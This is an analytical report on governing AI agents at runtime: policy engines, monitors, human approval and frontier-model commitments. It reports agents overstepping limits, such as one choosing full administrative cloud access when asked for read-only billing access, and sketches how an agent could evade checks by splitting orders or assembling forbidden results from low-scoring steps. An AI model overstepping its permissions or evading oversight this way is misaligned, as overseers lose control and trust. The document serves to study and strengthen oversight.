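$$D=\begin{cases}\text{deny} & \text{if } d_q=\text{deny for some } q\in Q\\ \text{review} & \text{if not, but } d_q=\text{review for some } q\in Q,\ \text{or } G=0,\ \text{or } Q=\emptyset\\ \text{allow} & \text{otherwise}\end{cases}$$

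One prohibition therefore outweighs any number of permissions, whatever the order of the rules. The UPA paper is inconsistent about this. One passage always ranks "deny" above "approve" and "allow", but another compares the rules' priority numbers first, which would let a permission override a lower-priority prohibition. The prototype decided all nine published test cases correctly, but none is described as a conflict between rules of different priority.

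The installation gets the verdict "review" because its documents don't show that an accountable person accepts the change. They are in order but show only that the preparations are complete.

The duties that UPA attaches to a verdict can include logging, notification, seeking approval, and removing personal data from a text before a model sees it. These duties can take far longer than the decision. In the prototype's tests, a scan for passwords and keys added about 0.01 milliseconds on average, but the tool that removes personal data added 2.4 seconds. If a mandatory duty fails, UPA marks the whole action as failed. This protects the company only if the duty runs before the action. If an email goes out and the notification then fails, marking the action as failed doesn't unsend the email.

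The software at the enforcement point then carries out the action, blocks it or holds it for approval. VeriWeave records the matching rules, the assessment of each document and the version of the rule set, so someone can repeat the decision later.

### What the VeriWeave tests measured

The VeriWeave team tested its engine on 60,000 synthetic cases covering public administration, health care, finance, software engineering and office work. Some cases included attacks, such as outdated documents, forged signatures or a harmful action requested through a different tool. The engine gave the right verdict in 98.9% of cases and never passed a case it should not have. Two conventional access-control methods were right in 58.6% and 49.5% of cases, but the right verdict was often to ask for evidence or refer the case to a person, which neither method can do.

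The answer key followed the same principles as the engine, so the high score mainly shows that the software does what its designers intended. The tests in which the team removed one part at a time are more informative.

| Part removed | False passes, share of all cases |
|---|---|
| Evidence check | 28.73% |
| Priority of prohibitions | 21.15% |
| Review of unknown actions | 12.84% |
| Mandatory human review | 8.90% |
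| Use of the correct rule version for the date | 6.65% |
| Check for contradictory evidence | 0.08% |

The ranking depends on how often the generator produced each kind of case. A company whose agents often encounter contradictory documents would probably lose more than 0.08% by dropping that check.

The team also wrote 150 scenarios based on EU and Austrian law. Two people with relevant experience judged them independently and agreed on every one, allowing 80, sending 20 to review and denying 50. VeriWeave again made no false pass, but it sent 30 of the 80 permissible actions to a person. Open Policy Agent and Cedar, running equivalent rules, did the same. Gemma 4 31B, a language model, matched the human judges in 146 cases and also made no false pass. In the other four, it sent to review one action it should have allowed and three it should have denied.

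In Canale's benchmark, a rules program beat three language models, but the rules also defined the right answers. Here people defined them, so the two results only appear to conflict. The VeriWeave team had marked the 30 disputed scenarios for review before the judges saw them. The engine correctly followed its rules, which were more cautious than the judges' decisions.

The absence of false passes is also weaker evidence than it sounds, because only 70 of the 150 scenarios called for anything other than "allow". Even for similar scenarios, zero errors in 70 trials is compatible with a false-pass rate of up to 4.2%. The team tested a working service, which handled 40,040 requests without a failure, but the paper reports no trial with a real company's agents. UPA has been tested less, and its authors, who all work for the vendor SuperAgentX AI, call their results preliminary.

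### Rules about sequences

An agent may have good reason to read a confidential file and good reason to email someone outside the company. But if it reads the file and then sends the email, it may be leaking the file. An engine that judges each action separately would allow both.

Kaptein, Khan and Podstavnychy (2026), in *Runtime Governance for AI Agents*, argue that rules should therefore apply to an agent's path, the sequence of steps it has taken so far. They write each rule as a function

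$$\pi_j(A, P_i, s^*, \Sigma) \in [0,1]$$

where $A$ is the agent, $P_i$ its path up to step $i$, $s^*$ the action it proposes next, and $\Sigma$ a shared record of what all the company's agents have done. The result is meant to be the probability that the action would break rule $j$. A conventional access rule is a special case that considers only the agent and the type of action.

The engine can keep a short summary of the path instead of rereading all of it each time. The summary might include the highest sensitivity of any data the agent has read and whether a person has given approval. If the agent has read a file rated 3 on a scale of 4, the paper's rule against leaks gives any outside email a score of 0.75. The engine could then allow the email, pause the task to ask for approval, or block the email and end the task. Such a rule will also flag harmless emails, because it checks whether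 the agent has read the file but not whether the email contains anything from it.

Scores from several rules can add up to an unwanted block. Kaptein and colleagues combine them as

$$v_i = 1-\prod_j (1-\pi_j)$$

so ten rules that each give an action a score of 0.05 produce a combined score of 0.40. They warn that a large set of rules could stop actions that no single rule would stop. Kyvvu, the company that employs two of the three authors, sells an engine based on these ideas, but its scores so far only indicate how serious a concern is. The company doesn't yet have the data to turn them into reliable probabilities.

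Some violations involve more than one agent. A bank may separate the agent that advises on mergers from the one that trades shares. If the advisory agent reads about a pending deal and then delegates a task to the trading agent, each may stay within its own permissions while together they breach the barrier between them. Detecting this requires an up-to-date shared record $\Sigma$. In Kyvvu's engine, updates reach the record with a delay, so Kaptein and colleagues acknowledge that the engine may miss violations when many agents act at once. Two agents acting at the same time could each pass a check against a record that doesn't yet include the other's action. Making every agent wait for the latest record would prevent this but slow the agents down, and Kaptein and colleagues suggest it only for the most sensitive barriers.

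Agents that can run their own code pose a further difficulty, because an agent could write one script that both reads the file and sends the email, and the engine might treat the script as a single step. Running such scripts in a closed environment that reports each operation separately would solve this, but Kaptein and colleagues say that connecting that environment to the engine still needs engineering work. Their paper contains no experiments, so it supports path rules by argument only.

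The argument for checking an agent's actions together is strong for simple patterns. In *Governing What You Cannot Observe*, Marín and Chaudhary (2026) give the example of an agent that makes five transfers of $4,800 to the same account. Each transfer looks normal alone, but five in a row suggest that someone is splitting a large sum to stay below a reporting limit. Their engine, RiskGate, looks for such patterns and for gradual changes in an agent's behavior. It exists as a software library, but they have left measuring its performance to later work.

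### When the engine itself fails

If every action has to pass through the engine, a crash leaves all agents either blocked (fail-closed) or unchecked (fail-open). Kaptein and colleagues consider fail-closed the only acceptable default where regulation requires guarantees. They also recommend backup engines, constant monitoring, and time limits after which an unanswered request counts as blocked.

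At a release gate, failing closed usually only delays the release. At runtime, it can halt all of a company's agents at once, and blocking some actions is more dangerous than allowing them. UPA's sample rules for a gas terminal let a safety agent stop a transfer of liquefied gas when sensors detect a leak. If the engine crashed during a leak, a fail-closed design would block the command to stop the transfer. The same rules require validated sensor data. Without validation, no rule would permit the stop, and UPA would deny it by default.

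It seems better to set each action's default by which mistake does less harm. Stopping the transfer could fail open, so that it is allowed if the engine fails, and restarting it could fail closed, so that it is blocked. A physical emergency switch outside the engine would be safer still, because it would work even if someone had chosen the wrong default.

### Measures that can be undone

UPA's sample rules let the agent stop the gas transfer on its own but require a control-room supervisor to approve the restart. In the banking example, an agent that detects a high fraud risk may place a temporary hold on a payment and alert the fraud team, but it needs a fraud officer's approval to reject the payment or block the account. Automatic action is easier to justify when somebody can undo it, though undoing it may not reverse its consequences. A temporary hold, for example, can make a customer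 miss a rent payment.

Eslamimehr ranks the measures against a misbehaving model by severity. The controller can lower usage limits, disable tools, require stronger proof of identity, redirect users to an approved fallback, pause the service or restore an earlier version. To quarantine a model (Eslamimehr calls this containment), the software first confirms that it has the right model, then lets running tool calls finish, withdraws the model's access to traffic, sends users elsewhere and signs a receipt. The model can return only with a new approval.

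Similarly, RiskGate's automatic controller can tighten an agent's limits or, as a last resort, shut the agent down, but it can't loosen them. This prevents an attacker from gradually training the controller to be lenient, but repeated false alarms can leave a useful agent with very little freedom until someone outside the controller resets it.

None of these measures starts unless a monitor notices the problem, and adding monitors helps less than it seems. If two monitors each miss 5% of serious incidents and their errors are independent, both miss 0.25%. But monitors built on the same data or the same model tend to fail together. Let $\gamma$ be the largest probability of a shared breakdown and $\varepsilon_j$ the largest miss rate of monitor $j$ otherwise. Eslamimehr's bound on the chance that all of them miss an incident is

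$$\gamma + (1-\gamma)\prod_j \varepsilon_j$$

With a 1% chance of a shared breakdown, the bound for the two monitors is about 1.2%, and adding more similar monitors cannot bring it below 1%.

Rollback also can't undo what a system has already done. Reinstalling the chatbot's old index would stop the new wrong answers, but customers would still have the advice they had already received. Rollback requires an old version that works. VeriWeave's sample installation includes a rollback plan among its documents, and SAGE requires a rehearsal before release.

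### Turning enforcement on

A company that starts blocking actions on the first day will discover its bad rules when they stop work. VeriWeave's plan therefore starts with logging and verdicts that are not enforced. It extends enforcement beyond a few kinds of action only once the company understands where the engine disagrees with existing practice, how much reviewing it causes and how to handle incidents. Kaptein and colleagues recommend a similar trial for every new rule, because a change affects all agents at once. In this trial, the engine first scores a representative sample of past and current work without acting on the scores.

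Such a trial can reveal problems like the 30 needless reviews in the VeriWeave test. Before switching to a new rule set, the team would also run stored cases through both versions and list every action that the change newly allows, denies or sends to review. The list might show, for example, that a one-line edit the programmer thought harmless would send 400 more cases a day to a review team of three.

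But like the logs that Zhao and colleagues studied, a trial without enforcement can't show how agents behave after a refusal. A blocked agent might give up, ask for help or look for another tool that achieves the same result. The first enforced rules therefore need close observation, and it makes sense to start with actions where a mistaken block would do little damage. Neither plan gives a numerical test for moving to the next stage, such as a maximum share of needless reviews, so a company under pressure to finish could move on too early.

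### What the engine never sees

An engine evaluates only what someone submits to it, so whoever selects the options keeps much of the power over the outcome. For example, a purchasing agent limited to twelve approved vendors might always propose the same one. The engine checks the vendor and the amount and allows every order. Each decision is correct, but the agent has in effect chosen the company's supplier. Release gates have the same weakness. If three versions of a chatbot would pass, the team can submit the most profitable one, and the gate will approve it even if another is safer.

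Referring the order to a person only partly helps, because the person only decides whether to approve one vendor. A supervisor who would have picked a different vendor will probably approve this one if they see nothing wrong with it.

Engines are still useful despite this objection. A ban on sending secret data outside the company applies no matter who chose the email, and stricter rules leave the selector fewer options. Path rules, which examine the steps an agent has taken, also prevent some evasion. If purchases above €5,000 need approval, an agent could split an €8,000 order into two €4,000 orders, but a rule that adds up recent orders to the same vendor would catch this. A path rule can't account for a vendor the agent never proposed, though, because there is no step to examine.

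A more capable agent that remembered its past scores could learn to assemble a forbidden result from steps that each score low. Kaptein and colleagues assume that current agents don't plan around the engine, but they call this assumption fragile.

Companies could set rules for how proposed actions are selected, such as requiring three quotes for every large purchase, keeping a record of rejected versions, or having a separate system propose alternatives. Each rule limits the selector's freedom without removing it. An agent required to get three quotes, for example, can submit its favorite alongside two deliberately bad ones. The published tests of VeriWeave and UPA don't measure how much influence the selector keeps, because every case starts after the proposed action has been chosen.

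## Human approval compared with automatic enforcement

Many of the verdicts described so far leave the decision to a person. UPA suspends certain actions until a person approves them, and VeriWeave sends a person every action that no rule covers. These designs work only if the person reads each request and refuses the bad ones. The most direct evidence on whether people do this comes from programmers who use coding agents, because these agents may ask for permission dozens or hundreds of times a day.

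Claude Code, Anthropic's coding agent, offers both kinds of control. In manual mode, it asks the user to approve or reject an action before it runs a command or changes a file. In auto mode, a second language model judges the action instead. *Auto mode is now the default in Claude Code* (Anthropic, August 2026) announced that new sessions for individual and team subscribers would start in auto mode, and supported the change with an experiment comparing the two modes.

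### How the check decides

According to Anthropic's *How we built Claude Code auto mode* (March 2026), Claude Code lets the agent read files and edit the project's own files without a check, since programmers can review and reverse those edits. Most other actions, such as shell commands and web requests, go to the check, which applies more than twenty blocking rules and then assesses whether the user authorized the particular action. The check receives the user's messages and the agent's actions but not the agent's explanations, so the agent can't use them to get an action approved.

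The check has two stages. The first gives a quick yes or no and leans towards blocking. If it objects, the second stage reasons about the case at length and makes the final decision. A blocked agent receives the reason and usually looks for a safer way to do the task. After three blocks in a row, or twenty in a session, Claude Code returns to asking the user.

Anthropic reports that one of its employees asked the agent to set up read-only access to billing data, and the agent chose a role with full administrative control of the cloud account. The check detected the mismatch and stopped it.

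### The experiment with a planted command

Anthropic hired 1,053 professional testers through a research vendor for a coding study. The testers worked in a purpose-built environment and knew they were being evaluated, but not on what. Partway through each session, the text of one permission prompt changed to a clearly dangerous command, and the vendor recorded whether the tester approved it. Approving it did no harm because only the displayed text had changed. The automatic check then judged the same commands.

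The testers stopped 143 of the 1,053 commands (13.6%), and the check stopped 937 (89%). Anthropic also published how often only one of the two stopped a command, which is enough to calculate how often both did and how often neither did.

| | Check blocked | Check allowed | Total |
|---|---|---|---|
| Tester stopped | 137 | 6 | 143 |
| Tester approved | 800 | 110 | 910 |
| Total | 937 | 116 | 1,053 |

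If either a tester or the check could have vetoed a command, together they would have stopped 943 commands, or 89.6%. That is six more than the check stopped alone, a gain of about half a percentage point. If the testers' misses had been independent of the check's, the testers would have caught about 16 of the 116 commands that the check let through. They caught six, so those 116 commands were probably harder for people to catch as well.

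This calculation assumes that people behave as they did in the study, where they saw every prompt. People who saw only a few doubtful cases each day might read them more carefully, but the study didn't test this.

The testers also did worse in longer sessions. They stopped about 17% of the commands planted early on but only about 5% of those planted after 50 or more prompts, while the check's rate stayed flat. The two figures come from different people, because each tester saw only one planted command. Anthropic doesn't say whether it randomized when the command appeared. If it didn't, the testers who reached 50 prompts may have been the ones who clicked fastest, and the drop would overstate how much any one person tires.

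### How far the result can be trusted

Anthropic was testing its own product, and it profits if customers leave the agent running for longer. It reports that, among its business customers, auto mode users complete about 25% more sets of code changes. The outside vendor recorded the testers' choices, which gives some protection against bias. But Anthropic describes the planted commands only as clearly dangerous, so a reader can't tell whether the commands closely resembled the cases its check was built to block.

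The hired testers worked in an artificial environment and had no code of their own to lose, so they had less reason to read the prompt than a programmer about to wipe a week's work. But people who know they are being evaluated may take more care than usual. It is hard to say which effect was stronger, so the 13.6% is a poor estimate of what programmers do when working on their own code.

The most serious omission is the rate of false blocks. A check that blocked every command would have scored 100% in this experiment but been unusable. Anthropic doesn't report how many harmless actions the check would have stopped in the same sessions, or how many harmless prompts the testers rejected. The figures Anthropic published in March fill part of this gap.

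| Test of the check | Cases | Error |
|---|---|---|
| Ordinary actions in employees' sessions (March) | 10,000 | 0.4% falsely blocked |
| Real cases of the agent exceeding its instructions (March) | 52 | 17% falsely passed |
| Invented attempts to send private data outside (March) | 1,000 | 5.7% falsely passed |
| Planted commands (August) | 1,053 | 11% falsely passed |

The 17% comes from so few cases that the true rate could plausibly be anywhere from about 9% to 30%. Anthropic also changed the check between March and August, so the 0.4% may not apply to the version that stopped 89% of the planted commands.

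Most actions are harmless, so even a 0.4% rate of false blocks adds up to many mistakes. Suppose, for illustration, that one action in 1,000 is dangerous. Out of 10,000 actions, the check would rightly block about eight and wrongly block about 40, so five blocks in six would be mistakes. A person asked to review every block would soon learn to approve the actions without much thought. Sending the block back to the agent avoids this, and after a mistaken block the agent usually only has to try again.

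The same arithmetic weakens one of Anthropic's examples. About 10% of sessions at Gusto, a customer, contain at least one block, which Anthropic presents as evidence that the check is useful. If a typical session had 25 checked actions, false blocks alone would affect 9.5% of sessions.

Anthropic also examined real sessions from May and June that its safety systems had flagged. A language model graded how severe any harm was and whether the user had explicitly asked for the action. Serious harm that the user hadn't asked for, such as deleted rows in a live database, occurred in 6.3% of the sessions with manual approval and 2.4% of those in auto mode. Unlike the experiment, these sessions involved real projects. But the users chose their own mode, and those who kept manual approval may have done so because their work was riskier.

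On this evidence, the check is probably safer than a user who clicks through prompts, but the evidence doesn't compare it with a person who reads each request carefully. In March, Anthropic wrote that auto mode was "not a drop-in replacement for careful human review" for changes to critical infrastructure, and in August the company still advised users to review such changes themselves.

### Single prompts and whole plans

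Claude Code's users reject 3% of permission prompts but 39% of the plans the agent presents for a whole task. Anthropic takes the difference as a sign that many people approve single prompts by reflex, a habit often called approval fatigue.

Part of the difference must have other causes. Most single commands are harmless, so even a careful user would approve nearly all of them, and someone who rejects a plan may only want a different design. Still, plans have advantages for a reviewer. The user sees a plan once, in ordinary language, before any work has been done, and can judge it against what they wanted.

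A single approval prompt often gives the user little to judge by. *Don't Let AI Agents YOLO Your Files* (2026) analyzed 290 reports of problems with agents and files, and user review contributed to 105 of them. In 31 reports, the prompt showed a command but not its effect. For example, `python3 setup.py` looks routine but runs whatever code the file contains. In 80 reports, the user had switched to approving everything automatically, sometimes to avoid hundreds of prompts in a session. The paper concludes that frequent, uninformative prompts push people to approve everything automatically.

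Claude Code users show the same tendency. Anthropic reports that by June 2026, half of the active users of its command-line version had written standing permissions for shell commands, many of them broad enough to allow almost anything. A quarter of interactive sessions started with permission checks bypassed. So a company that requires manual approval may still have agents acting without it.

A high approval rate is also a bad measure of trust. *Let the Agent Do It?* (2026), a study of how software practitioners make permission decisions, warns that repeated approvals may come from habit, fatigue or the pressure to deliver. An engine that took these approvals as evidence that a type of action was safe would make a permanent rule out of decisions that people may have made only because they were tired or rushed.

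These findings favor asking people fewer, broader questions. *From Delegation to Action Approval* (2026), another exploratory study of developers, suggests that the agent confirm the goal and scope before it starts. It also proposes an untested hypothesis that developers review requests less closely as requests accumulate in a session.

But approving a plan can't replace checking the agent's actions, because the agent may depart from it. The agent that chose the administrator role was carrying out a reasonable request.

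### Attention as a limited budget

If people pay less attention with every request, an engine that escalates more cases can end up less safe. Turan (2026), in *Oversight Has a Capacity*, models this effect. He wrote a set of 125 actions that a coding agent might take, chosen to be difficult, and labelled 42 as safe, 52 as needing approval and 31 as forbidden. A language model scored the risk of those that simple rules couldn't settle. The engine allows an action with a score below the threshold and sends the others to a reviewer, whose reliability depends on how many cases have come before:

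$$r(\ell)=\max\bigl(0.2,\ 1-0.02\,\max(0,\ \ell-C)\bigr)$$

Here $\ell$ is the number of reviews so far and $C$ is the reviewer's capacity. With a capacity of 25, the reviewer catches every dangerous action in the first 25 reviews, 90% at the 30th, and 20% from the 65th onwards.

A high threshold lets dangerous actions past the engine, while a low one sends the reviewer so many actions that the reviewer lets dangerous ones through. Turan calculated the share of dangerous actions that got past both the engine and the reviewer.

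| Reviewer's capacity | Best share of actions to escalate | Danger let through at that share | Danger let through if everything is escalated |
|---|---|---|---|
| 10 | 64% | 56% | 69% |
| 25 | 64% | 42% | 57% |
| 50 | 72% | 22% | 39% |

At every capacity, escalating all actions was worse than escalating about two thirds of them. The best share to escalate would probably be much lower in ordinary work, because two thirds of Turan's actions were unsafe to run without approval, while real agents' actions are mostly harmless.

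These results come from a simulation with no human reviewers. Turan chose the fatigue curve himself and says that the result follows from it. The model therefore shows that more escalation can make a system less safe if people tire in roughly this way. Turan names a trial with real reviewers as the next step, which would be needed to find out whether they do, and after how many reviews.

In the Claude Code experiment, Anthropic's testers missed about 83% of the planted commands even early in their sessions, which suggests that Turan is far too optimistic in assuming that a fresh reviewer makes no mistakes. If programmers at work perform similarly, fatigue is the smaller part of the problem, and reducing the number of prompts won't help enough unless the remaining ones are also easier to judge.

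People also disagree about what is dangerous. Turan had a language model stand in for human reviewers and label the 125 actions in three roles. It labeled 87 of them safe as the "pragmatic" reviewer and 45 as the "cautious" one. Agreement among the three roles, measured by Fleiss' kappa, was 0.52, where 0 means no better than chance and 1 means complete agreement. Real people might agree more or less, but if they differ this much, a company has to decide how cautious it wants to be before it can judge whether its engine escalates the right cases.

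### The case for keeping people involved

*AI Agents Push Humans Out of the Loop* (Mitchell, Ghosh and Passi, 2026) argues against removing the human approver entirely, even though a company might see 13.6% against 89% as a reason to do so. Agents are useful because nobody has to spell out their steps in advance, but that also means nobody can test every possible sequence of steps beforehand. Some mistakes will appear only while the agent is working, and some of those will be hard or impossible to undo, so somebody has to be able to judge them as they arise.

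The check's errors provide more specific support for this argument. When Anthropic examined the dangerous actions that its check had allowed, it found that the check had usually identified the danger but wrongly concluded that the user had consented. For instance, a user might ask the agent to "clean up" a proposed set of code changes, and the agent might treat this as permission to overwrite the project's shared history. Only the user knows what the request was meant to cover, and asking is often the easiest way to find out.

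*Do User-Authored Permission Policies Improve Protection Against AI Agent Overreach?* (2026) cites a benchmark in which automated permission systems showed the same weakness, missing some overreach when the user's instructions were deliberately ambiguous. The paper's own experiment compares approval of each action, automated review, and rules that users write themselves. It measures both whether the control blocks excessive actions and whether the agent completes the required ones, so it can detect the false blocks that Anthropic's comparison left out.

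Mitchell and colleagues think that supervising an automated system makes people worse at supervising it. The user watches a stream of actions too fast to follow, sees the agent's proposal before forming an opinion, and rarely practises the underlying skill any more. In 1983 the psychologist Lisanne Bainbridge called a version of this the irony of automation. The better a machine is, the less prepared its operator is for the rare times it fails. Mitchell and colleagues add that if developers train agents on users' approvals, approvals from tired users could teach the agents to write proposals that are easy to approve without careful checking.

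Mitchell and colleagues answer three objections. The first is that people may adapt to agents as they adapted to search engines, but a search engine returns a page to read, while an agent asks for permission to act. The second is that better explanations may help, but people rarely study them closely, and a fluent explanation can increase misplaced trust. The third is that agents may become so well aligned with their users' wishes that nobody needs to watch them. Mitchell and colleagues reply that nobody has shown this, and that training on users' preferences can't solve the problem when those users are no longer paying attention.

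The first reply is weaker than the others. It shows that supervising agents is harder than using a search engine, but not how much people could improve with practice. Much of the evidence on declining skills also comes from essay writing, other kinds of automation and personal accounts, and less comes from long-term studies of people who supervise agents.

The case for human judgement doesn't require a person to approve every command. Mitchell and colleagues themselves recommend letting the agent act alone within set limits and leaving checks that need no judgement to software. Like Turan, they regard expert attention as scarce.

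### Testing whether review is real

An approval log can record approvals from someone who never read the requests. *Agent Reliability Profiles in Financial Services*, a working draft by Hsu, Bankhwal and colleagues (2026), would require companies to prove that approvers read them. It sorts agents into five tiers of autonomy. In the third, a person approves every material action, and in the fourth, the agent handles the whole task and asks for help only when it is uncertain or meets a defined hazard.

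A company can place its agent in the lower of these two tiers only if the logs show that reviewers take time, sometimes edit a proposal and sometimes reject one. If the approvals are consistently reflexive, the agent counts as the more autonomous kind, even with approval prompts switched on. This matters because Hsu and colleagues think an agent that acts alone within well-tested limits may be safer than one that relies on an inattentive person. Their draft gives no threshold for how fast or uniform approvals must be to count as reflexive.

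Review time and rejection rates are indirect signs of how carefully a reviewer checks, because a reviewer may be quick when the cases are easy and may reject nothing when nothing is wrong. Planted errors measure this more directly. The software occasionally proposes a harmless but plainly incorrect action, and blocks it if the reviewer approves it. The catch rate is the share of these actions that the reviewer rejects. Anthropic's experiment was in effect a large test of this kind.

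A reviewer must catch 29 planted errors without a miss before a company can be 95% confident that the reviewer catches at least 90% of such errors. This is the same calculation that produced the figure of 299 clean trials for the chatbot. At one planted error a day, the test takes about six working weeks, and each error takes some of the reviewer's attention away from real cases. Pooling a team's results is faster but can hide one person who approves everything. The planted errors also have to resemble real ones, or reviewers will learn to recognize them as tests.

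Mitchell and colleagues propose using missed errors as a trigger for a break, a change of task or retraining. They collect many other measures, which address different causes of poor review:

- Reviewers record their own opinion before they see the agent's proposal, so that the proposal doesn't sway them.
- At high-stakes moments, the software asks a question such as what evidence would change the reviewer's mind.
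- The agent finishes a logical unit of work and presents the changes together, which gives the reviewer some context.
- Companies limit the length of sessions, rotate reviewers between tasks and have them regularly do the underlying work without AI.
- The person who approves an action doesn't benefit from its approval, and nobody judges reviewers by how many cases they close.

The last measure would exclude the ordinary user of a coding agent, who both wants the task finished and approves its steps. That conflict of interest may be tolerable for most programming, but a company could assign a second person to approve a payment or a change to a live database.

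Mitchell and colleagues acknowledge that some of these measures carry risks. Timing each approval is workplace surveillance, and a manager could use the data to assess staff. Reviewers who know the target can also meet it without reviewing anything, by leaving the window open if the company tracks minutes per request, or by rejecting a few requests at random if it tracks rejections. The share of planted errors that reviewers catch is harder to fake. The measures draw on research into other kinds of automation, and the paper doesn't report a trial of them on people supervising agents.

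### Three modes of oversight

An engine can reduce the amount people have to review by choosing when a person looks at an action. In Governance-as-Code, Paul and Nandy assign each action to one of three modes according to how autonomous and critical it is.

In synchronous oversight, the action waits until a person approves it. This mode is for actions that nobody can undo, such as permanently deleting the finance team's forecasts. In asynchronous oversight, the system acts at once and puts the case in a queue, where a person must review it before a deadline. This suits moderately risky actions that a person can reverse, such as a temporary hold on a suspicious payment. In statistical oversight, the system acts alone and people review a sample of its work. This suits high-volume work such as the chatbot's 12,000 daily answers.

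Synchronous review delays the work, and under a heavy load it turns into the reflexive clicking that Anthropic observed. Asynchronous review protects people only if a reviewer reaches the case while the action can still be reversed. Paul and Nandy therefore require the engine to compare the length of the queue with the reviewers' capacity, though that check would not detect reviewers who keep up by approving cases without reading them.

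The sample size has to be calculated. Paul and Nandy set the sample large enough to detect a 5% deviation in quality with 95% confidence, and report that the chatbot team's 50 answers a day fell far short. They don't give the number required, and their description fits more than one calculation. Finding at least one bad answer when 5% are bad takes a sample of 59, so 50 would nearly be enough. Estimating the share of bad answers to within five percentage points takes about 370, which fits "far short" better.

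Both calculations assume that the reviewer recognizes every bad answer in the sample. With a catch rate as low as the 13.6% in Anthropic's experiment, 59 answers would reveal a problem only a third of the time:

$$1-(1-0.05\times 0.136)^{59}\approx 33\%$$

A reviewer with 59 answers and a whole morning should do much better than a tester interrupted mid-task. Even so, a company needs to measure the catch rate before it chooses the sample size.

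### Automating where the rules are clear

Governance-as-Code sorts actions by what could go wrong, whereas *Escaping the Agreement Trap* (O'Herlihy and Català, 2026) sorts them by how well automation has done so far and how clear the rules are. O'Herlihy and Català work at Reddit, a discussion site where each community has its own rules in addition to the site's general policy. They tested the idea on an AI model's past decisions to remove or approve posts.

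Agreement with human moderators proved a poor measure of whether a model follows the rules, because a vague rule can support both removing a post and keeping it. O'Herlihy and Català had a second language model check each decision against the written rules. The second model classed the decision as clearly defensible, plausibly defensible or indefensible, and noted whether the rules could also have supported the opposite decision. In a sample that overrepresented contested posts, the first model and the moderators disagreed 6,760 times, and the second model judged the first model's decision defensible in 80.6% of those cases.

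Their Governance Gate uses these audits to determine where the model may act alone. A community passes if it has at least 25 audited decisions, at least 90% of them are defensible, and the rules are ambiguous in at most 15%. Decisions in all other communities go to people.

The gate would automate 78.6% of decisions. Of these, 2.72% were indefensible, compared with 5.66% of decisions without the gate. If the 5.66% refers to the same set of decisions, about 16% of the decisions sent to people had been indefensible, so the gate separated the troublesome communities from the rest.

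O'Herlihy and Català describe the result as a 64.9% reduction in risk, but their two rates imply a smaller one:

$$1-\frac{2.72}{5.66}\approx 52\%$$

They don't explain the difference. Their results for three versions of the gate suggest an answer.

| Version | Communities automated | Indefensible share of automated decisions | Stated risk reduction |
|---|---|---|---|
| Lenient | 84.7% | 3.08% | 57.1% |
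| Standard | 77.4% | 2.76% | 64.9% |
| Strict | 62.7% | 2.36% | 75.7% |

All three stated reductions match what you get by multiplying the first two columns and comparing the product with a starting rate of about 6.08%. For the standard version, this gives $1-(0.774\times 2.76)/6.08\approx 64.9\%$. The paper doesn't state the 6.08%, which is inferred from the match. If the inference is right, the stated reduction increases when the gate automates fewer decisions as well as when it chooses better ones, and a gate that automated nothing would score 100%. The 52% better measures how much safer the automated decisions are.

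Even the 52% is probably somewhat optimistic. The gate selects communities with few indefensible decisions, and the reported rate comes from those same decisions, so communities that passed by luck make the result look better. With only 25 audited decisions, a community whose true rate of indefensible decisions is 15% would meet the 90% requirement about a quarter of the time. Auditing a fresh set of decisions after the selection would remove this error.

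A language model produces the audits, so they share the weaknesses of such judges. When 121 people rated 30 of the cases, their ratings correlated with the model's at 0.66, which is reasonable but far too low to treat the two sets of ratings as interchangeable. Reddit has not used the gate, so there are no results on how moderators would handle the cases it left to them. Those are the hardest cases, and moderators who see no others may need longer for each one.

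In a further experiment, O'Herlihy and Català audited the same 37,286 decisions from one large community three times, each time with a fuller version of its rules. With only the headings, the rules were ambiguous in 18.2% of decisions, and the community would have failed the gate. Adding short descriptions reduced the figure to 8.8%, and the community would have passed. The full text, with examples and exceptions, reduced it to 7.4%. The share of defensible decisions rose only from 97.4% to 98.1%. A few sentences of explanation under each rule could therefore have moved that community's cases from its moderators to the software.

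## What triggers action on frontier models

Reddit's moderation leaves a long record of similar decisions to audit, but no such record exists for frontier models, the most capable AI models of their day. A company releases only a few a year, and each may have abilities no earlier model had, so the rules have to cover situations that haven't occurred yet.

Lawmakers usually identify frontier models by the amount of computation used to train them. According to *Automated Compliance and the Regulation of AI* (O'Keefe and Frazier, 2026), California's SB 53 applies above $10^{26}$ operations, and the EU AI Act presumes that a general-purpose model has "high impact capabilities" above $10^{25}$. In 2023, training a model with $10^{26}$ operations cost roughly $100 million. Software could easily apply these thresholds, but O'Keefe and Frazier note that reasoning models have complicated the link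 between training computation and ability. AI companies' own rules mostly refer to abilities instead.

### If-then commitments

Holden Karnofsky, who helped develop the idea of if-then commitments in 2023, described them in a 2024 primer for the Carnegie Endowment, an American think tank. Under such a commitment, if a model has capability X, its developer must have safeguards Y in place, and must delay deployment or development until they are.

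His example concerns chemical and biological weapons. The "tripwire" is a model that can advise a malicious person well enough to give them a substantial chance of producing and releasing a catastrophically damaging weapon. A developer with such a model may deploy it only where a determined person would reliably fail to get that advice. It must also store the model where terrorists are highly unlikely to obtain the weights (the numbers that make up a trained model), because anyone who has them can undo the training that makes it refuse dangerous requests. A developer that can't meet both conditions shouldn't deploy the model or even keep it, which probably means pausing development at the first warning signs.

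The idea appealed to people who disagreed about how close such dangers were. A company that expects its models never to reach the tripwire gives up little by promising to follow the rule, and the rule doesn't restrict harmless models. But an engine couldn't apply Karnofsky's example as written, because "substantial chance" and "reliably fail" need numerical thresholds. Tests also have to measure the risk indirectly, since nobody can ethically let a malicious person try to build the weapon.

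By the time of the primer, Google DeepMind, OpenAI and Anthropic had published frameworks along these lines, and sixteen companies had announced they would write similar ones. OpenAI's framework graded each risk as low, medium, high or critical. OpenAI could deploy a model only if its grade with safeguards in place was medium or below, and could develop it further only if that grade was high or below.

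That is close to a decision rule, but people decide which level a model has reached. In 2025, OpenAI reported that an internal Safety Advisory Group had reviewed the test results for its models o3 and o4-mini and determined that neither reached the High level in biology and chemistry, cybersecurity, or AI self-improvement. The commitment therefore depends on human judgement, which would be risky to automate while a measurement such as METR's time horizon depends so heavily on the scoring rule.

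### How firmly the frameworks commit a company

Stelling, Murray and colleagues (2025), in *Evaluating AI Providers' Frontier Safety Frameworks*, graded twelve companies' frameworks in December 2025. They used 65 weighted criteria adapted from risk management in industries such as aviation and nuclear power. For each company on each criterion, they recorded a score, the passage it was based on and a suggested improvement.

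Anthropic scored highest with 34%, and Cohere lowest with 8%. Stelling and colleagues also calculated what a company would score if it matched the best of the twelve companies on each criterion.

| Area | Median score | Best practices combined |
|---|---|---|
| Risk governance | 20% | 75% |
| Risk treatment | 21% | 54% |
| Risk identification | 16% | 47% |
| Risk analysis and evaluation | 17% | 39% |
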